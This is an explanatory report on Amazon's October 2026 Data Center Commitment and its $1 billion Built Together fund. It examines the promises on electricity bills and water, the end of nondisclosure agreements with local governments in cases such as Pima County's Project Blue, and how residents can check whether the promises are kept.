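# Amazon's October 2026 Data Center Commitment: what it promises and how to judge whether it is kept

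## What Amazon announced and why

The Amazon Data Center Commitment is a company statement about how Amazon builds and runs its data centers, the buildings full of computers that store data and run software, including AI, for users elsewhere. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), published it on 2 October 2026. Alongside it he launched Built Together, a program of more than $1 billion over five years for communities that host Amazon's data centers, starting in the United States. Amazon was responding to public opinion, which had turned against new data centers, and its promises cover electricity bills, water, secrecy, jobs and local spending. Because the Commitment is voluntary, no agency is responsible for enforcing it, so residents, county officials and reporters will have to check for themselves whether Amazon keeps its promises.

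AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, rents out computing power and storage over the internet, so a bank or hospital can run its software on Amazon's machines instead of buying its own. It is one of the few "hyperscalers", companies that run data centers on the largest scale. Others include Microsoft, Google and Meta. Amazon opened its first data center in Virginia in 2006. Amazon says it has invested more than $190 billion in the state since 2010, a figure that includes its second headquarters.

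### What a data center needs

A data center needs land, a lot of electricity, cooling, and permission to build. Amazon's planned campus in Somervell County, Texas, has unusually convenient access to the first three. The site is near the town of Glen Rose, on land that the power company Vistra owns next to its Comanche Peak nuclear plant. Dedicated transmission lines will carry electricity straight from the plant. Amazon expects outside air to cool the computers for roughly 84% of the year. For the rest, it will draw on an industrial cooling reservoir whose water is too salty to drink.

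Few counties have a nuclear plant next to a spare reservoir. Elsewhere, a data center usually draws power from the same grid as its neighbors and may draw water from the same utility. Most disputes start over these shared supplies.

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. In cool weather, operators can blow outside air through the building. On hot days many of them evaporate water to chill that air, so their demand for water tends to peak in the same weeks as everyone else's. Engineers distinguish withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes in, from consumption, which is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates.

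Company reports often use two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. AWS reported a worldwide PUE of 1.14 for 2025, meaning that for every 100 units of electricity its computers used, cooling and other overhead used another 14. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the liters of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the computers. In its fact sheet for Georgia, AWS (2026) gave a worldwide WUE of 0.12, based on water withdrawn.

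If a site's computers draw a steady 100 megawatts all year, they use 876 million kilowatt-hours. At Amazon's average ratios, the whole site would use about 1 billion kilowatt-hours and withdraw about 105 million liters of water. A site in a hot, dry county could be well above that average. A company can also improve both ratios every year while its total use rises, because it keeps adding buildings. Totals matter more than ratios to a water authority, and AWS publishes some of them. In its Virginia fact sheet, AWS (2026) reports that it withdrew about 996 million liters (263 million gallons) in Northern Virginia in 2025.

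The fourth requirement, permission, is mostly local. A county board or planning commission typically decides whether a data center can be built on the land. State agencies then rule on matters such as air permits for backup generators, and a state utility commission approves the rates that the data center and other customers will pay. Opponents can intervene at each of these stages.

AI has led companies to build much larger data centers. An ordinary website can run on a handful of machines, but training a large AI model means splitting a calculation across thousands of specialized chips that constantly exchange results. These chips work best close together, and each draws far more power than an ordinary processor. Running the finished model for millions of users takes many more chips. Small data centers went unnoticed in American towns for decades, according to the Associated Press story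 *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (ABC News, 2026). Some of the new ones are far larger than football stadiums and use more energy than small cities. The same story cites a United Nations University estimate that data centers will account for nearly 3% of the world's projected electricity use by 2030.

In July 2026, Amazon raised its capital spending forecast for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion. Capital spending covers long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Data centers account for only part of the total, but it gives a sense of how much money depends on local permits.

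### The opposition by autumn 2026

About 6 in 10 Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, support limiting the number of new data centers, according to a poll the Associated Press cited in its report on Amazon's announcement. A majority were also "extremely" or "very" concerned about data centers' effect on electricity prices or the nearby water supply.

Data centers are even less popular when pollsters ask people about their own surroundings. Fortune (2026) reported a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans would oppose a data center in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear or gas plant. *Amazon's answer to data center backlash* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a March poll by the *Washington Post* and the Schar School in which only 35% of people in Virginia, one of the country's main data center markets, said they would be comfortable with a new one being built there.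 The three polls asked different questions, so they don't establish a trend. But the Virginia result is awkward for the industry, because Virginians have had longer than almost anyone to get used to data centers.

Fortune lists complaints about electricity demand, industrial-scale water use, noise, strained infrastructure, and tax breaks that leave residents to cover the costs. By autumn, state and local officials had taken up these complaints. In July, New York imposed a statewide moratorium, temporarily banning approvals of new large data centers. In Loudoun County, Virginia, officials were objecting to an 800,000-square-foot Amazon project on a former university campus. Data centers had also become an issue in the November midterm campaign, and candidates risked little by opposing them because majorities of both parties favored limits.

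In remarks published by the Lexington Institute, a policy research group, Amazon's Shannon Kellogg argued that calls for moratoriums are often about more than data centers and stem from broader questions about affordability, growth and infrastructure (Kellogg, 2026, *Shannon Kellogg Full Transcript 7.31.26*). That is probably partly right, but it is also a convenient explanation for Amazon. Free college courses and home insulation are a sensible response to general anxiety about the cost of living, but not to problems with a nearby substation, well or humming cooling system.

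Rivals had moved first. In January, Microsoft said it would pay the full cost of powering its data centers and stop asking localities for tax breaks. The same month, OpenAI promised that its Stargate data center project would not raise electricity prices for its neighbors. In March, seven companies, including Amazon, signed a White House pledge to supply the electricity for their new sites and pay for any grid upgrades involved. Microsoft also gave up nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with governments that month. *Amazon makes vow to data center towns* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published in Taipei Times, describes all of these commitments. Amazon gave up NDAs about seven months after Microsoft did. Google and Meta followed later in October, according to *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026).

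### The announcement of 2 October 2026

Garman announced the promises in *The race our nation can't afford to lose* (Garman, 2026), a signed post of about 3,000 words on Amazon's corporate news site. He spent a good part of it on argument before presenting the Commitment and Built Together. He opened with the Second World War and the interstate highways, which the US government began building in 1956. He then warned that local moratoriums could make the country lose the AI race and set out to rebut "myths" about water and electricity.

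Garman made much of his case by comparing data centers to the interstate highways. He called data centers the largest infrastructure buildout since the interstates and said that, like the highways, they are a matter of national security as well as prosperity. He also said that private industry is "picking up the tab" for data centers, whereas taxpayers paid for the highways.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the interstates were public property, planned by agencies that answered to elected officials and open to any driver, while a data center belongs to a company that chooses where to build and sells what the building produces. The claim about taxpayers also needs qualifying wherever a state or county has granted a tax abatement, which is a reduction or waiver of taxes meant to attract a project. Garman conceded that the technology and energy industries could do better in some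 areas.

The Commitment has four parts: communities, jobs, engagement and responsible operation. Amazon promises that its facilities will not drive up local electricity bills and that it will publish annual figures for energy and water use. Garman also wrote that Amazon no longer uses NDAs with the government agencies it works with, and the company said it holds open houses where it operates. Leaders in Richmond County, North Carolina, told WSOC TV that they had signed such agreements before Amazon's project there became public in June 2025 (*Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies*, 2026).

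Garman announced Built Together in the same post as the Commitment, but the two are separate. The Commitment covers how Amazon builds and operates its data centers, while Built Together funds community college, trades training, energy-efficiency upgrades and local projects. A county could receive all the Built Together money it hoped for and still see Amazon fall short on electricity or disclosure. Built Together's $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, only about nine cents for every $100 of Amazon's forecast capital spending in 2026.

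### The promises one by one

The table includes the water goal in the fifth row, which is older than the announcement, because Amazon relies on it whenever it defends its water use. "Water positive" means returning more water to communities than the company's direct operations use. The last five rows cover Built Together.

| Promise | New or existing practice | Figure or date attached | Who could check it | What happens if it is broken |
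|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers will not drive up local electricity bills | Existing; Amazon signed the White House pledge in March 2026 | No increase | State utility regulators and consumer advocates, in rate cases | No penalty under the Commitment; a utility can enforce its own contract with Amazon |
| Publish energy and water use | Partly new; AWS already published efficiency ratios and some regional water totals | Every year | Anyone who reads the figures; utilities hold the meter readings | A missing report would be obvious, a vague one less so; no penalty |
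| No NDAs with government agencies | New; Richmond County leaders had signed them by June 2025 | In force by 2 October 2026 | Officials whom Amazon asks to sign; residents, through public records requests | Officials can refuse to sign and say so publicly; no penalty |
| Hold open houses in host communities | Existing | None reported | Anyone who attends | Loss of goodwill |
| Become water positive | Existing goal | 2030; 75% of the way at the end of 2025 | Outsiders, if Amazon gives volumes for each project | Amazon misses its own target; no community has a claim to the water |
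| Spend on host communities | New program; Amazon reports spending more than $1 billion over the previous three years | More than $1 billion over five years | Recipients, and reporters who add up the grants | No claim without a signed grant agreement |
| Cover community college costs left after financial aid | New program; open at eight Virginia colleges by November 2026 | Access for more than 300,000 students over five years | The colleges | Students lose the aid; colleges can enforce only what Amazon signed |
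| Train workers in skilled trades | New target | Up to 100,000 a year by the end of 2028 | Amazon and its construction partners, who hold the enrollment records | Hard to break, since "up to" sets no minimum |
| Pay for energy-efficiency upgrades | New program | More than 30,000 homes and 300 schools and community buildings | Owners and school districts | No claim without a signed agreement |
| Fund local priorities chosen with officials and community groups, and report the outcomes | New program; Amazon already ran local funds, such as one in Montgomery County, Missouri | Every year | The officials and groups involved | Amazon can reduce or redirect money it has not contracted to pay |

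The commitment is weakest in the last column. Any legal consequences for breaking a promise come from other documents, such as utility contracts or grant agreements. In Indiana, for example, Amazon guarantees that it will pay the utility Indiana Michigan Power for at least 80% of its projected demand, whether or not it uses the electricity. The utility can collect that money regardless of Garman's post.

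The figure of 300,000 students is an estimate of how many could use the program, and far fewer may enroll. The upgrade targets are easier to check, because a school either has its new equipment or it doesn't. The promise about electricity bills, which residents probably care about most, is the hardest to test. A household can see that its bill went up, but showing whether Amazon caused the rise requires working out what the bill would have been without the data center. That usually takes a rate case, expert witnesses and access to the utility's numbers.

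### Old practice in a new document

Amazon presents the Commitment as a formal statement of what it already does. That description is fair for electricity. When Amazon signed the White House pledge in March, it wrote that it paid its full electricity costs, including grid upgrades, under long-term agreements with utilities. It made the same point in a June letter to Governor Greg Abbott of Texas and again publicly in August, when it also repeated its water goal and its support for reporting water data. The October text contains little about bills or water that Amazon had not already said in 2026.

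The Commitment should therefore not change expectations very much. If a town objected in August to a practice that Amazon has now written into the Commitment, it will still have that grievance a year later. The promises to end NDAs, publish fuller annual figures and provide the Built Together money are the most likely to change anything, because they depart from past practice.

Because the commitment codifies practices Amazon says it already follows, anyone can start checking it without waiting for the company's next report. If Amazon has been paying its full costs, the evidence should already be in the records of the rate proceedings it says it has joined in Indiana, Missouri, Ohio, Oregon and Virginia. A county official weighing a new project can also ask a counterpart in Eastern Oregon, where Amazon has operated for more than 15 years, what the company's presence has been like.

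The claim also gives local negotiators some leverage, because a company that already does these things should lose little by agreeing to them in a contract with a county. If Amazon's lawyers resist putting a sentence from the Commitment into a binding agreement, officials should ask why and consider what the answer suggests about how firm the practice is.

On NDAs, Amazon has reversed its practice rather than formalized an existing one, since it was asking officials in Richmond County for secrecy as recently as last year. Garman described the change as something Amazon had already made, but did not say when it took effect. It is unclear whether officials who signed NDAs before the change are now free to talk.

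## The end of nondisclosure agreements with governments

Whether an official who signed an NDA for Amazon can now talk depends on the contract. Few residents have seen one of these contracts, but reporters and campaigners have obtained several through records requests and lawsuits. Those documents are the best evidence of what Amazon has given up and what it could still keep secret without breaking its commitment.

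### How the agreements work

A company looking for a data center site needs to know early whether a county has enough land, power and water, so it talks to local government long before it applies for anything. For years, developers have asked officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement before discussing a potential project, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. Officials therefore agree to keep a project secret before they know much about it.

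Who signs a nondisclosure agreement varies by place. In Pima County, Arizona, the procurement director signed for the whole county. In Orange County, Virginia, ten officials signed, some of them elected. More than a dozen officials in San Jose, California, including the mayor, signed at Google's request, according to the First Amendment Coalition, which sued the city for records. Developers may also approach private landowners, as NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reported from Mason County, Kentucky.

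After officials sign a nondisclosure agreement, the project tends to go by a code name, such as Project Blue or Project Eagle. Officials can't name the company and may have to withhold how much electricity and water it wants. Some agreements cover even the existence of the talks, so an official who tells a reporter "I can't discuss Amazon" has already revealed too much.

An NDA can't override a state's public-records law, so a county must still release any document the law makes public. But these laws usually exempt some material, typically trade secrets, and companies rely on the exemptions to have passages blacked out. An NDA can also require the county to warn the company before it releases anything, which gives the company time to go to court.

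Records laws also give residents only limited help. They cover documents but not a supervisor's answers at a public meeting. Residents can't ask about a project they don't know exists, and a reply may not arrive until after the vote.

The practice is widespread. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had an NDA. The institute is not a neutral source, since it wants Congress to prohibit these agreements, but it credits the figure to a *Virginia Mercury* article by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby, which readers can check.

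### Reasons for secrecy, and objections

The most familiar reason for secrecy is the price of land. Owners will ask for more if they learn that one of the world's richest companies wants their field. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), written for the data center industry, acknowledges that negotiating under an NDA or through a shell company can get developers better deals on land and subsidies, or let them play one location off against another.

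That last advantage hurts counties. Suppose a developer tells each of two counties that the other has offered a bigger tax abatement. If officials in both have signed NDAs, they can't ask each other whether that's true, and each county may raise its offer to beat one that doesn't exist.

Officials sign anyway because they fear losing the project to another county that is willing to sign. State agencies sometimes encourage them to sign. In Frederick County, Maryland, the state Commerce Department promoted NDAs for an Amazon project, according to records that a local group obtained and shared with Boondoggle's *REVEALED*. An economic development officer can reasonably argue that signing gets the county an early look at a large investment, and that many such talks end without a deal.

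Developers also want to protect tenants' identities, financing terms and engineering designs, according to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). Microsoft cited early security considerations as a reason it used to ask for NDAs. Other developers have cited insider trading rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*, presumably because an official could trade on news of an unannounced deal. But publishing the news would also solve that problem, and one more campus is unlikely to move the share price of a company that plans to spend $220 billion this year.

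These reasons justify much less secrecy than the agreements impose. The argument about land prices no longer applies once the buyer has secured the land. Security is a good reason to withhold a floor plan, but it has little to do with how many gallons a site will take from the town's wells in August. Electricity is a harder case because a site's power demand gives rivals an idea of how much computing a company is adding. But the utility has to plan for that demand, and its other customers may share the cost, so they have a strong claim to know how much power the site will need.

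Critics object mostly to the timing. *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (Noël), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that companies hide the details until they have secured permits, subsidies and approvals, when residents can do little. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which opposes many corporate subsidies, adds that taxpayers often help pay for projects they aren't allowed to hear about. Hawkins (2026) reported for NPR, in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, that residents in Louisiana were surprised to learn that local and state officials had been negotiating with a tech company under NDAs.

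### Pima County and Project Blue

The clearest record of an Amazon NDA, from signature to public vote, comes from Pima County, which includes Tucson. Project Blue was a plan for up to ten data centers on 290 acres of county land near the fairgrounds. Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) dates the county's agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to 1 March 2023. The agreement's text refers only to an "undisclosed counterparty", but a line at the top of the document identifies it as AWS.

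The Arizona Daily Star reported that the agreement required the county to keep Amazon's confidential information secret for five years or until the project was complete, whichever came first. This included all nonpublic information about the company and "the nature, content and existence of the parties' commercial relationship". The county needed Amazon's consent to disclose any of it, except where public-records law required disclosure. In that case, the county had to give Amazon ten days' notice so that the company could seek a court protective order.

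The county also agreed not to tell its own personnel the company's name unless the law required it, according to the document Arizona Luminaria (2025) obtained. That clause was more harmful than the ban on talking to the press, because the people in government whose job was to examine the project might not have known which company was behind it.

A second NDA followed in June 2024, with a Delaware company called IPI Management LLC, which represented other financial backers. It protected a long list of material, from cost and real estate data to source code. It was due to run for 18 months, and officials cited it when they declined to name the operator or give the site's expected water and energy use, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

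Both agreements were in force on 17 June 2025, when the Board of Supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell the land. More than two years after the county signed with AWS, residents still had no official confirmation of the company's name. Supervisor Jen Allen, who opposed the project, told Arizona Luminaria (2025) that making such a decision under an NDA was "challenging and shocking". According to Tucson Spotlight's *Secrecy around Project Blue prompts calls for NDA limits*, the secrecy kept key details from some elected officials as well as the public.

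Pima County was the seller, so if hiding a rich buyer or tenant keeps land cheap, as the usual argument goes, the county's taxpayers stood to lose from the secrecy.

Details of Project Blue became public within weeks of the vote. On 14 July the city of Tucson released a 47-page development agreement that included the project's expected water and energy use. Around the same time, County Administrator Jan Lesher mistakenly released a one-page memo from 2023 that identified Project Blue as AWS, and Arizona Luminaria published the story. Supervisor Matt Heinz, who supported the project, told the Arizona Daily Star that Lesher had technically violated the NDA. The county then refused to give the Star the memo, although it had already given it to a competitor.

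Murphy wrote in the trade publication Arizona Builder's Exchange that the county applied the notice clause to another request. It told the requester that it was notifying the company, which had ten days to provide a court order protecting the information.

Amazon's exact role remains disputed. Beale Infrastructure, the developer, said it had no agreements with AWS and that there was "no company behind Project Blue other than Beale Infrastructure". AWS said it had previously carried out standard due diligence in Arizona. Two county memos from 2023 name AWS as the end user. Plans may have changed by the time of the vote, but the county was still bound by its nondisclosure agreement whether or not they had.

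In August 2025 the Tucson City Council voted unanimously against annexation, which would have given the site city water. Secrecy contributed to that decision. Beale switched to air cooling and continued the project outside the city limits. So the NDAs did little to help the developers, which may help explain why the industry has become more willing to give them up.

In September 2025, the supervisors voted 4 to 1 to change their rules, with both supporters and opponents of the project in the majority. The county must now publicly name the companies involved before any vote. Heinz described the requirement as 90 days' notice of a project's details, including the end user. Had that applied to Project Blue, residents would have known about Amazon by 19 March 2025. In an earlier Pima County newsletter, Allen had sensibly proposed that NDAs could protect truly proprietary information, but not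 basic facts such as water use, energy use and the number of buildings.

### Ten signatures in Orange County, Virginia

In Orange County, Virginia, only a lawsuit revealed who had signed nondisclosure agreements. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a land conservation group, had requested records about the rezoning of Wilderness Crossing, a 2,600-acre development that included data centers. The county withheld some records and redacted others, so the group sued under Virginia's Freedom of Information Act in October 2023.

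The following month the county handed over NDAs that ten local officials, including elected supervisors, had signed "for the benefit of Amazon.com, Inc. and its affiliates", according to Piedmont Environmental Council's *Breaking update on PEC’s VFOIA lawsuit against Orange County* (2023). The case ended in December without a hearing, so no judge ruled on whether the county had broken the law by withholding the records, as the group thinks it did.

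The records also showed how Amazon's NDAs divided the local government. According to the Piedmont Environmental Council (2024), Amazon wanted to deal only with officials who had signed, and someone at the county excluded others, including planning commissioners who had asked to take part. Planning commissioners advise on whether land suits a proposed use, which they can't do well without knowing what the use is.

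The group also said the documents suggested that county officials had failed to ask hard questions about power and water. The group opposed the rezoning, so it had reason to read them that way. Still, an official who can't consult an engineer, a neighbor or even a colleague will find it hard to ask good questions. The group pointed out that all this information should have been available more than a year earlier, before the rezoning decision.

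### What Amazon's wording covers

Garman wrote that Amazon and AWS "no longer use non-disclosure agreements with government agencies we work with", a sentence WSOC TV quoted in full. This is firmer than Cooter's account, which described Amazon as considering a halt. Had Amazon followed this policy in 2023, Pima County's procurement director would have had no nondisclosure agreement to sign. The statement still leaves room for secrecy in four ways.

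The sentence is about what Amazon does now. Amazon says that most of its old agreements lapse once a project becomes public. The Pima agreement doesn't fit that description well, because it has a fixed term that could run until 1 March 2028. It covers only nonpublic information, so the county can presumably discuss facts that are already public, such as Amazon's name. Anything still unpublished, including the county's communications with Amazon, would stay confidential. The day after Garman's post, Novaknown noted that Amazon had not said whether it was releasing agencies from existing agreements.

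Amazon's promise to end nondisclosure agreements mentions only agencies, but Orange County's NDAs named individual officials. Most people would count an agreement with a sitting supervisor as an agreement with the government, and Amazon should too. It is also unclear whether the promise covers private utilities or the nonprofit groups that many counties use to recruit employers. Those organizations often know a project's power demand before the county board does.

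*WIRED* asked Amazon whether its promise covers contractors who negotiate on its behalf, and Amazon did not answer, Novaknown reported. In Wharton County, Texas, Amazon is preparing a $10 billion campus called Project Eagle near Boling, a town of fewer than 400 people. CRE Daily's *Amazon’s $10B Houston Data Center Project Hits Snags*, citing the *Houston Chronicle*, reports that county officials signed an NDA with VisionFirst Advisors, a consultancy that had already worked on other Amazon projects. As a result, residents have struggled to learn more about the project.

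The most serious gap is that a county official could still sign a nondisclosure agreement with Amazon's consultant, which would keep the official just as silent as an agreement with Amazon. This would get around the new policy, though Amazon may not have planned it that way.

A Wharton County resident can also find out a lot without the county's help. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2026) has a public registration, dated 5 August, for one Project Eagle building. It lists Amazon Data Services, Inc. as the owner of a 189,060-square-foot building with an estimated cost of $300 million and a completion date of September 2027. BIC Magazine found four more registrations for buildings of the same size and cost. Water and electricity use are harder to determine. CRE Daily reports a peak demand of 75 megawatts for ten buildings, which seems low for a $10 billion campus, and adds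 that Amazon has not finalized its total needs.

Amazon's promise applies to "our projects", but companies like Amazon also rent space in data centers that others build. If Beale builds Project Blue and AWS turns out to be the tenant, Amazon could say that the project and any NDA were Beale's. The county's second agreement, with IPI Management, would have hidden nearly as much as the first.

The promise also lacks a start date. Richmond County's leaders signed their NDAs before June 2025, so Amazon could have stopped using them at any point in the 16 months before the announcement, or only that week. Anyone checking the promise can safely count from 2 October 2026. An NDA that Amazon signed with an agency in August 2026 would be embarrassing but might not contradict Garman, while one signed in November would.

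### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft's policy is better than Amazon's on the most important of these points. When Microsoft gave up NDAs with local governments in March 2026, it also said it would look for active ones around the world and contact those governments to end them. Virginia Business' *Microsoft vows to end secret data center agreements with local governments* dates the announcement to 18 March. Officials in towns with old Microsoft NDAs can therefore expect to hear from the company, but Amazon has made no such promise to officials in Pima County.

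Microsoft was also more open about the limits of its policy. *Putting communities first* says the company will still try to keep trade secrets and competitively sensitive information out of records releases where the law allows, such as the detailed design and security specifications it has to submit for a building permit. Microsoft would handle questions about existing records case by case. Amazon has probably kept the same option, since a company doesn't need an NDA to ask a county to withhold a trade secret.

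*谷歌停止在数据中心项目中使用保密协议* (2026), a Chinese business news report from 第一财经, says a Google spokesperson confirmed a policy change in October: the company will no longer ask local officials to sign NDAs when it plans new data centers. Specifying "local officials" avoids one ambiguity in Amazon's wording, though the policy as reported concerns new projects. After criticism of its secrecy over Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana, Meta said it was reviewing its use of NDAs, as Cooter reported, but a review does not commit it to any change.

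A case in Georgia shows why it matters what happens to existing documents. Reporters at the Atlanta television station WSB-TV obtained agreements between tech companies and local governments, including a Google agreement with the Douglasville-Douglas County Water and Sewer Authority that had page after page blacked out. In one development agreement with the authority, even the company's name was redacted. WSB-TV reported on 11 November that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all announced plans to end or phase out NDAs with local governments (*Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center*, 2026).

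"Phase out" is the station's wording, and it would be a step back from Garman's claim that Amazon had already stopped. Georgia reporters should ask each company whether it has stopped using the agreements or is still phasing them out. They should also resubmit their old records requests to the water authority to see whether it redacts less. Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments on data centers* (2026) counts 331 data centers planned, under construction or operating in the state, so there are many projects to request records about.

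*'It's impossible to build without them'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Sam Burleigh, who helped start a citizens' group in Montour County, Pennsylvania, dismissing the companies' commitments as "propaganda". That seems too harsh for Microsoft's offer to end existing contracts, which a local government can act on. But nothing requires Microsoft to keep its policy, as WisPolitics reported, and nothing requires Amazon to keep its own.

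### The Raskin inquiry

Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle on 29 September 2026 about their nondisclosure agreements with government officials, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Jamie Raskin Probes Secret AI Data Center Deals* (2026). He published the letters the next day. He asked about agreements that conceal taxpayer-funded incentives and special exemptions from tax, environmental and zoning laws, according to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2026).

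Amazon announced its new policy three days after the date on the letters, and Google and Oracle later dropped their NDAs too. Raskin's supporters credit him with all three decisions, as Jones and Easley (2026) do in *Jamie Raskin Is Scoring Big Wins For The American People*, a partisan newsletter. This is only partly convincing for Amazon. The company can't have put together the Commitment and a billion-dollar program in three days, and Microsoft had already given up NDAs in March. But the letters gave Amazon a good reason to add a sentence about NDAs, and it could have done that at short notice.

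Dropping NDAs also does not answer Raskin's questions. A full reply from Amazon would include the agreements it has signed and might show when it stopped signing them. In September, Raskin was in the minority party and could only request answers. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and he is expected to chair the committee, which can issue subpoenas.

On 7 December Raskin extended the inquiry to Elon Musk's SpaceX and the developer QTS. Common Dreams' *After Pushing Other Tech Giants to Drop Data Center NDAs* (2026) reported his concern that NDAs had kept residents of Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, from learning about projects' energy use and pollution. The new letters ask the companies for a list of every US data center they own, operate, finance or plan, and for NDAs signed with officials, public employees and public utilities, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国民主党盯上马斯克*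 (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Naming these three groups defines the problem better than Amazon's phrase "government agencies". Raskin also asked whether the companies had used NDAs to restrict how officials answer the public or respond to records requests.

QTS responded that it no longer signs such agreements with state and local governments. OpenAI had said much the same about its own NDAs in November, after the midterm elections.

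### Laws that restrict NDAs

A company can only promise to stop asking officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, while a law or ordinance can bar officials from signing them with any developer, consultant or shell company. Such a ban would close the gap in Wharton County without anyone having to determine whether VisionFirst was speaking for Amazon.

State lawmakers have made uneven progress toward banning data center NDAs. In Wisconsin, Representative Clint Moses introduced a ban after Menomonie, a city in the area he represents, signed an NDA, but the bill stalled in the Legislature. Moses welcomed Microsoft's change in March but told Wisconsin Watch (2026) that the state still needed a law to keep local governments from signing NDAs. By the start of October, Pennsylvania had a ban and there was a bipartisan bill in the US House, according to The Business Index's *Big Tech's Secret AI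 Data Center Deals Have Become a Political Liability* (2026).

Counties and cities don't have to wait for either. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* recommends local ordinances that prohibit NDAs with data center developers, and in some places with other large economic development projects. Pima County chose a milder rule, which allows some confidentiality early on but requires disclosure before a vote. This rule is probably easier to pass, and it protects what matters most, since residents can accept a few months of confidentiality if they get the facts while the board can still reject the project. But a later board could repeal it. A county can also write disclosure duties into its contract with the developer.

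### Questions and records requests

A resident or reporter can start by asking each board member at a public meeting whether they or anyone on the county's staff have signed a confidentiality agreement about a data center, and with whom. If an official says "I can't answer that," it suggests that such an agreement exists.

Amazon should answer four questions in writing:

1. On what date did it last sign an NDA with a government agency or official?
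2. Does the promise cover consultants, developers and shell companies acting for Amazon, and sites that Amazon leases?
3. Will it release every agency and official from the agreements they have already signed?
4. Will it tell local governments that they can disclose a site's expected water and power demand before they vote?

The third should be easy, because if most of the old agreements have lapsed, Amazon gives up very little by sending each county a one-page release.

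Records requests can test the answers. It is a mistake to ask only for "NDAs with Amazon", because the text of the Pima agreement never named the company and Wharton County signed with a consultant. These requests cast a wider net:

- Every confidentiality agreement since January 2023 that concerns a data center or a particular parcel of land, whoever the other party is.
- Every notice the county has sent a company about a records request, with the company's reply. These show whether a notice clause is still delaying releases.
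- Any letter since 2 October 2026 that ends or changes an NDA.
- Emails and calendar entries for meetings with site-selection consultants, including any that use the project's code name.

Readers can send the same requests to the public water authority, any publicly owned electric utility and the state's economic development agency. In Orange County, the state agency had been the go-between for the county and Amazon.

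| What the records show | What it means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| An NDA between an Amazon company and a government agency, signed after 2 October 2026 | Amazon has broken its promise | Publish it and ask Amazon to cancel it |
| An older Amazon NDA that officials still obey | Amazon has kept to its wording, but the secrecy continues | Ask Amazon for a written release |
| A newer NDA with a consultant or developer working for Amazon | Amazon may say that the promise doesn't apply | Ask who hired the firm and who benefits from the agreement |
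| No NDA, but heavily redacted documents | The county is probably relying on an exemption in records law | Ask which exemption covers each redaction, and appeal if the answer is weak |

An empty reply is harder to interpret, because Amazon may have stopped asking for secrecy, or it may have started approaching counties later or through someone else. It helps to record three dates for each new project: when anyone working for Amazon first contacted the county, when the public learned the company's name, and when the board voted. In Pima County, the public learned the name after the vote. If Amazon's new policy is working, the public should learn it months before the vote.

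## The $1 billion community fund

Giving up NDAs costs Amazon almost nothing, but it has committed more than $1 billion over five years to Built Together. It has specified amounts for only about $200 million of that, with more than $100 million for community college endowments and roughly $100 million for training centers. The other roughly $800 million has to cover efficiency upgrades, water projects and whatever host counties ask for. The program will help many of the people it reaches, but the sums look small next to some of Amazon's targets.

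| Part | Who it is for | Target | Amount stated | What to count each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community college costs | Students in certain certificate and associate degree programs | Access for 300,000 students over five years | Over $100 million, as endowments | Students paid for, average payment, credentials finished |
| Training centers | People seeking jobs with Amazon or its construction partners | Up to 100,000 workers a year by the end of 2028 | Roughly $100 million | Trainees, hours of training, jobs six months later |
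| Efficiency upgrades | Homes, schools and community buildings | 30,000 homes, 300 other buildings | None | Buildings finished, cost of each, change in energy use |
| Water projects | Watersheds and water systems near data centers | None | None | Gallons measured, and where |
| Flexible local money | Local governments and community groups | None | None | Every grant, with its size and recipient |

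*Amazon launches new data center commitments* (Capelouto, 2026) describes the spending as going to "data center counties". County lines are a crude measure of who is affected by a data center. A family just across the county line may hear the cooling fans and get nothing, while a family 30 miles away in the host county qualifies. Amazon has been more flexible in Virginia, where access to the college program depends on which college a student attends.

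### Community college

Amazon promises to pay whatever a student still owes after financial aid, an arrangement colleges call a last-dollar grant. If a year of study costs $5,000 and a student has $3,800 in federal and state grants, Amazon pays the remaining $1,200. Because taxpayers pay first, Amazon's money can help more students. But the poorest students may receive the least from Amazon, because they usually get the largest government grants.

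The Virginia program partly corrects for this. According to Amazon, it covers fees, books, certification exams and required equipment, such as scrubs for a nursing student or steel-toed boots for a construction course. These costs can stop a student from continuing even when tuition is paid. Amazon's list does not include rent or child care, which can stop a student just as easily.

The program is open at eight colleges: Northern Virginia, Germanna, Piedmont Virginia, Southside Virginia, Brightpoint, Rappahannock, Reynolds and Laurel Ridge. Students can choose healthcare, IT, skilled trades, education, public safety or advanced manufacturing, so they don't have to prepare for a job in a data center. The range is wider than the examples Amazon gave in October, which were heating and cooling, fiber optics and IT.

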